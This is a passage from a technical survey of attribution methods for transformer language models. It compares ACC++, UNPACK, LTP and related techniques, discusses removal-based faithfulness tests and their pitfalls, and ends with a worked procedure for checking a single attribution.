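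Researchers can then split the query into a position part, an identity part and a remainder. Multiplying each part by the keys gives its share of the attention score. The remainder's share shows how much of the score the chosen properties fail to explain. But the method finds only properties that researchers thought to test, and if the position and identity parts overlap, their shares depend on which one they remove first.

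All these analyses treat the head as the natural unit, which may be wrong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into smaller components. In the model it examines, one pair of components makes several heads attend to the previous token, although the effect is much clearer in one head than in the rest.

### Tracing the attention weight through the softmax

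Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with the competition between positions directly. Their method, ACC++, asks what would have to be missing from the hidden vectors for a head to stop attending to a given position. It begins with the singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix:

$$W_Q W_K^\top=\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

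Each term pairs one direction on the query side, $u_k$, with one direction on the key side, $v_k$. ACC++ splits the hidden vector into the outputs of all earlier components and treats each component's contribution along each direction as a signal. It ranks these signals by integrated gradients of the attention weight, then removes them one at a time, highest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raises every position's score equally gets zero attribution because it doesn't change the weight.

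ACC++ starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and repeats this for every head it reaches. On the name-completion task, the resulting circuits averaged 154 links in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. An earlier version, which used a linear approximation instead of the softmax, produced circuits averaging 639 and 7,086 links. Smaller circuits aren't necessarily more accurate, but Franco and colleagues confirmed that removing the selected signals is enough to push the attention weights below the threshold.

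The signals also showed that one of GPT-2's name movers used different cues depending on the order of the names, which a list of heads would not show. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second in the opening pair, and the head found it through signals that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, since a language model wrote them. A separate check tested whether they fit the contexts with the strongest signals better than random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

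The links in ACC++ represent what caused heads to attend, while those in Information Flow Routes represent the content heads moved. When a feed-forward block produces a signal, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the block to produce it.

### One graph for queries, keys and values

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues propose UNPACK, a method that traces credit through both attention scores and values in one backward pass from the predicted token's logit to the embeddings. When credit reaches an attention head, UNPACK first divides it among the attended positions according to what each one added to the head's output. It then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value. The components that built each of these share its third in proportion to what they contributed to the attention score, for the query and key, or to the value vector.

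In the example with A and B, the head's output of 0.88 comes entirely from A. UNPACK would therefore give 0.29 to the last token for its query and 0.59 to A for its key and value. This is clearly better than giving the last token nothing, but the 0.29 doesn't measure its influence. If B's value were also 1, the output would be 1 whatever the query was, yet the last token would still get 0.29 for the attention to A. Chen and colleagues' sensitivity tests vary other parts of the method but keep the equal thirds.

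UNPACK also limits how far any step can amplify credit, because scores can grow enormously where contributions nearly cancel, as in relevance propagation. Without the limit, the token scores were about as good as chance.

To test the branches, Chen and colleagues started from heads in the known name-completion circuit and ranked the earlier heads by how much credit they received. They used 100 prompts and left out the heads in layer 0.

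| Starting heads | Branch | Expected source | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Query | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Key | Previous token heads | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK found a head with the expected role in at least 95% of cases. It also distinguished the branches, since S-inhibition heads appeared in only 48% of cases in the name movers' key branch, with a median rank of 10. This is good evidence that following queries and keys separately recovers real structure in the circuit that a single score per head or token could not express.

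The benefit for ranking input tokens is less clear. Chen and colleagues ran the AttnLRP study's test on 300 sentences, removing tokens from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted token's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085, Information Flow Routes 0.084, AttnLRP 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049. Information Flow Routes, which follows only values, did almost as well as UNPACK, which follows all three branches. On ordinary text, the tokens that direct attention may often be the same ones that supply content, or directing attention may have a small effect compared with supplying content.

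The query path made more of a difference for the repeated name. A name normally gets credit for the prediction of that same name, because the model can copy it. In the name-completion task, the S-inhibition heads should cancel this credit for the second "John". Chen and colleagues compared its credit with that of a name that occurs only once, and with the credit that the same position gets for an unrelated name. Under CP-LRP, which ignores queries and keys, the second "John" lost 67% of the credit for copying. It lost 89% under AttnLRP and 109% under UNPACK. The last figure means that its credit fell slightly below that for an unrelated name. No correct value is available for comparison, but this order is expected if the suppression works largely through queries.

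UNPACK's credit alone still doesn't identify the circuit. When Chen and colleagues put the layer-0 heads back into the ranking, those heads took most of the top places. One of them received 13.3% of the name movers' credit, compared with 1.5% for an important S-inhibition head. On control prompts where no name repeats, the layer-0 head's share was 13.6%, while the S-inhibition head's fell to 0.6%. Chen and colleagues compare the early components to a bias term because these components contribute about the same whether or not the task is present.

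In layers 2 to 6, the components of the known circuit appeared among the credited sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop was only about 15 points. Other components dropped by at most 19 points, so frequency alone separates the two groups poorly in layers 7 and 8. Ferrando and Voita had seen a similar pattern with Information Flow Routes. Subtracting the results for prompts with three different names removed several heads that had appeared on almost every prompt.

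This comparison depends on having a suitable control prompt. In another standard task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Chen and colleagues say this task has no matched control. The original study of the task used starting years ending in 01, but Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads remained important with these prompts, since the model still has to avoid 00. When they used years ending in 00 instead, the heads that compare the two numbers became less important.

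## Testing an attribution against what the model relies on

Researchers test whether a model relied on a word by changing the word and running the model again. They have to choose what to replace it with, how many words to change at once and which output to measure, so no version of the test is neutral. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes these choices part of its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way.

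### Four ways to remove words

Most tests use one of four procedures. In each, $f$ is the output of interest, usually the probability of the predicted label or token.

- Leave-one-out (or occlusion) removes a single token, runs the model and records how far $f$ falls. Repeating this for every token gives a list of effects to compare with the attribution scores.
- Comprehensiveness removes the highest-scoring tokens together, for example the top 20%. A good attribution should produce a large fall.
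- Sufficiency keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and removes the rest. Here a small fall is good, because it means that these tokens were enough.
- Input flipping removes tokens one after another in order of their scores and records $f$ after each step. If the highest-scoring tokens go first, the curve should drop quickly. Many studies repeat the test in reverse order and report the area between the two curves.

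The names of these tests are not standard. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the least important pixels first, so a small drop in the model's score is good.

Leave-one-out needs no gradients, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but it needs one run per token. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed a similar method that zeroes one token's representation at a time. It took 45 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.6 seconds for gradient times input.

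### Redundant and jointly needed inputs

Even a perfect removal test can disagree with a correct attribution. The functions $\min(1, a + b)$ and $ab$ both output 1 when $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of 0 for each input. The inputs are redundant in the first function, like "awful" and "terrible" in the same review, while the second requires both, like "not" and "bad" in "not bad".

With redundant inputs, setting $a$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives each input 0. Integrated gradients follow the line $a = b = \alpha$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each input gets

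$$\int_0^{0.5} 1\, d\alpha = 0.5.$$

When both inputs are needed, setting either one to 0 makes the output 0, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1. Integrated gradients give each a score of 0.5, as they did for the product $x_1 x_2$, because the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b = \alpha$, which averages 0.5 along the line.

| | Redundant: $\min(1, a+b)$ | Jointly needed: $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
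| Gradient with respect to each input | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall if both inputs go | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Integrated gradients divides the output between the inputs, and 0.5 each is a sensible division in both cases. Because the values are the same, they can't show whether the output would survive the loss of one input, as it would with redundant inputs but not with jointly needed ones. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but someone who read its zeros as contributions would conclude that the model used neither "awful" nor "terrible".

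A low correlation with leave-one-out is weak evidence against an attribution, especially on long, repetitive texts like the IMDb reviews in the study by You et al. Removing words both individually and in groups shows what the model relies on much better than either method alone.

### Unnatural inputs and the choice of replacement

BERT's pretraining included mask tokens, but an ordinary decoder-only model is never trained with a zero vector in place of a word. If replacing a word this way changes the model's output, the cause may be the missing word or the input's difference from the training data.

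Wu and colleagues show that this can badly distort a test. They removed pixels from a picture of a linnet in steps of 10%, ordering them by scores from gradient times relevance, raw attention or a random number generator. After 30% of the pixels had gone, the vision transformer's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 under all three, and further removal changed almost nothing, so all three did well on the test. Across three image datasets and three models, random scores often did about as well as established methods on the usual removal tests, and sometimes better. The order of removal also affected the rankings, with integrated gradients ranking best when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worst when the least relevant were removed first.

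Wu and colleagues propose dividing the pixels into ten groups by score, removing each group separately and checking whether higher-scoring groups have larger effects. Their coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random scores get about 0. On ImageNet, Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention got 0.46, rollout 0.25, raw attention 0.18 and integrated gradients 0.16. The test solves the problem with random scores, and removing a tenth of the pixels disturbs the picture less than removing most of them. But because it removes one group at a time, it has the same problem with redundant inputs as leave-one-out. The coefficient also depends on the number of groups. For gradient-weighted attention, it falls from 0.60 with five groups to 0.37 with 20.

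For text, the choice of what replaces a removed token can decide the result, as the switch to padding tokens did in one test of Jacobian Scopes. Huang and Chan varied whether the attention weights may change after the removal. Letting them change includes the query-key path in the test, while keeping the weights from the original run means the test mostly measures the loss of content. On one of their two main models, this choice moved the method that zeroes token representations from eighth place out of nine to first on a comprehensiveness measure, and moved their own method from first to seventh.

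Another response is to retrain the model on inputs with the high-scoring parts missing, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The changed inputs are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, but the test measures the retrained model, not the one that made the prediction. Training a model on such inputs from the beginning, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* recommends, avoids this objection but doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

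### Tests that reward high scores

Zhao and Shan tried in 2024 to make removal gentler with two measures called Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness). Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. It then compares the new next-token probabilities with the original ones:

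$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and $\Delta_0$ is that distance when every embedding is zero. Soft-NC reverses the masking probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens usually disappear, and reports $\Delta / \Delta_0$.

Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on Soft-NS without picking out the right tokens, because giving every token a high score keeps most of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores beat every established method in the comparison. They kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089, and raw attention kept 17 and got 0.052.

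Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.01 keep 13% of tokens on average. Raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.1, which keep 30%. The ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. They repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

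The correction works well for sufficiency. Random scores came last on IMDb on both main models and had the lowest average over five datasets on both. They averaged 0.427 on the first model, compared with 0.459 to 0.505 for the other methods, and 0.365 on the second, compared with 0.419 to 0.467. The correction works less well for comprehensiveness, where random scores still beat two or three established methods on each main model and on Llama-3.1-70B. Random scores therefore clearly perform poorly only on sufficiency, although Huang and Chan say they perform poorly under both corrected measures.

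The paper also introduces Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with softened attention weights and has the best average comprehensiveness on both main models. The lead is not very convincing, because on one model it comes entirely from a single dataset and on the other it is 0.520 against 0.517. The number of layers Grad-ELLM uses was also chosen separately for each dataset and model, according to the same measures used to evaluate it.

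### Attributions with the wrong sign

A high score usually suggests that a token supported the prediction, but the token may have counted against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, take the token or image region with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and replace it. If $w$ is the score and $\Delta C$ the fall in the model's confidence, the attribution fails when

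$$w \cdot \Delta C < 0,$$

for example when the score is positive but confidence rises. They average the results over three replacements: deleting the token, blocking attention to it and putting a mask in its place.

On two transformers that answer questions about images, random scores failed in 46.8% of cases. Raw attention failed in 45.4%, rollout in 43.4% and integrated gradients in 41.9%. Gradient times input failed in 50.1%, although it can assign negative scores. Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention failed least often, in 21.2% of cases.

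Raw attention's lack of negative scores, which Liu and colleagues blame for its high failure rate, is only part of the explanation. Gradient-weighted attention has no negative scores either, because it sets them to zero, so it must do better by choosing a different token. An experiment on simpler models with one attention layer also supports this. On Yelp reviews, multiplying attention weights by their gradients cut failures from 31% to 2%. Using only the size of the gradients, which leaves every score positive, still cut them to 15%.

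The test also treats a rise in confidence of 0.001 as a failure, the same as a rise of 0.5. In a model with a lot of redundancy, replacing one token rarely does much, so many failures could be little more than noise. The test is still useful because the other measures in the study barely distinguished attributions that failed it from those that passed.

### Agreement with another method

Comparing an attribution with gradients, as the GlobEnc study did, is much easier than removing words, but it shows only whether the two methods agree. Both can be wrong about what the model relies on if they fail in the same cases, such as in a flat region of the model, where small changes to the input barely change the output.

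Agreement between models is also not a reliable test of an attribution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether open language models can be used to explain closed ones. Rollout scores matched closely across models, with a median $r^2$ (the share of variance that one set of scores explains in another) of 0.861, but models with similar attention could respond quite differently when words were missing. Within a model, rollout shared almost no variance with the mean or maximum attention weight ($r^2$ of at most 0.054), although all three come from the same attention matrices.

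### Randomization tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested attributions by changing the model instead of the input. In one test, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. In the other, they trained a classifier on shuffled labels. An attribution that depends on what the model has learned should look very different after either change. Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture and seemed mostly to trace edges in the image.

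By this standard, rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI fail at the first step, because their scores don't depend on the classifier on top of BERT.

Replies to the randomization test mostly concern what passing or failing it proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task had confounded the results. If the object to classify is also the most prominent thing in the picture, an attribution map can look the same before and after randomization even if it depends on the model. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that strong activations in the lower layers tend to stay strong when the upper layers are randomized, so even a good attribution should keep some of its shape. They also showed that uninformative noise passes the test easily.

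These objections seem right, and they limit the test to ruling out attributions. If an attribution doesn't change at all when the model does, it can't be describing what the model learned. But passing the test is no evidence that the scores match what the model relies on.

### An impossibility theorem and its limits

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't reliably predict how a model responds to small changes to an input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which is based on Shapley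 values.

For a model with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1, completeness means the score must equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one function is the straight line $f(x) = x$, and another starts at 0, rises with a slope of 2 until $x = 0.75$, then falls with a slope of −2. Both go from 0 to 1, so the input gets a score of 1 in each case, even though a small increase from 1 raises the output of the straight line and lowers the output of the bent function.

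The general proof builds such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the model can represent simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can. If someone uses the scores to decide which of the two behaviours a model has, the rates of correct answers for the two behaviours sum to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than flipping a coin. A plain gradient, which isn't complete, does give the right answer for small enough changes.

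Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

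The theorem is easy to read too broadly. In the example with one input, the score of 1 correctly predicts that both outputs fall by 1 when the input returns to the baseline. Removing a word is more like returning an input to its baseline than like changing it slightly. Integrated gradients can still mispredict the effect of removal, as the examples with redundant and jointly needed inputs show, but that is because the inputs interact, not because of the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover some methods, such as rollout, but this doesn't guarantee that they are reliable.

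Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) follow the same advice in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but use training instead of brute force. They learn an ordering of a model's internal components such that keeping only the top $k$ preserves the model's answers, for every $k$ at once. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply because an ordering has no total to conserve and the method optimizes the task directly.

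That reply is sound, and the method leads a public benchmark for locating the components behind a task, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But the benchmark uses the same kind of intervention as the training, so the result shows that the ordering predicts the effects of those interventions, and it may not do so for others. The method also learns one ordering from many prompts, so it doesn't explain individual predictions.

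*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for correlated inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on either one. A ranking that always places one above the other can't be faithful to each model and also stay the same across models. A stable explanation of the task may therefore be wrong about the model in use.

### Attention, rollout, gradients and propagation on the same models

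*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares most of these approaches on six language models. Its own method, LTP, is close to relevance propagation, though the comparison includes no standard version of relevance propagation itself. LTP starts from the output vector of the correct token and works backward, using AttnLRP's rule for the softmax. It gives half of an attention head's credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys.

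The disruption test replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, and the recovery test does the same to all the other tokens. Both measure the probability of the correct next token over a range of cutoffs. The totals below are recovery minus disruption for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and higher is better.

| | Factual sentences | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
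|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

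LTP ranks first in every column, though not on every model. DePass beat it on factual sentences with Qwen3-4B, and averaged attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2-7B. Rollout did worse than random scores on factual sentences in all five models with at least 4 billion parameters, as expected if it credits early tokens regardless of content.

Raw attention does surprisingly well. It beats both simple gradient scores in every column and nearly matches LTP on questions about a paragraph. In Huang and Chan's results for Llama-3.1-70B, last-layer attention similarly ranks first on average for corrected sufficiency and a close second for comprehensiveness. In the LTP comparison, attention does well partly because the answer to a question often sits in one short span that the last position attends to, and partly because the test never removes special tokens, so attention to the start-of-text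 marker doesn't lower its score. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, attention falls far behind LTP.

Zero vectors are unnatural inputs for all of these models. As a check, the LTP study also scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the name-completion task and compared the scores with the effects of patching each head. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same in both rankings. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. This supports LTP's scores for important heads, but the study didn't run a similar check on its token scores.

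### Checking one attribution

Running the model a few dozen times can often show whether a particular score is right, which average results can't do. Suppose a method gives the word "immigrants" the highest score for the hate-speech label on the post "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants".

1. Write the claim as a prediction before running anything. For example, replacing "immigrants" should lower the probability of the label by more than replacing most other words would.
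2. Replace the word in several ways that leave a normal sentence, such as "tourists", "students" and "neighbours". Deleting it leaves "I don't hate all", which the model may find odd for reasons unrelated to immigrants. If the result depends on the replacement, the claim is too broad.
3. Make the same kinds of replacement for low-scoring words and for a few chosen at random. If these have effects as large, the high score has told the reader nothing about reliance.
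4. Check the direction of the change. If the probability of hate speech rises when "immigrants" goes, the word was counting against the label.
5. Change words together, for instance "immigrants" and "go back". If neither matters alone but the pair does, the model has redundant evidence and the single-word result of zero is misleading.
6. Run the attribution on similar posts that the model labels harmless. A word or component that gets high credit there too, as the early layers did in UNPACK's control prompts, probably has little to do with hate speech.
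7. If the method held attention fixed, repeat the replacement with the attention weights frozen at their original values. A much smaller effect than before suggests that the word works largely by changing where the model attends, which the method could not have credited.

The report then needs to show the attribution alongside the replacements and their effects, and state the target and baseline used to compute the scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study using attributions report such choices, since a reader who sees only the shaded text can't tell what the shading measures.
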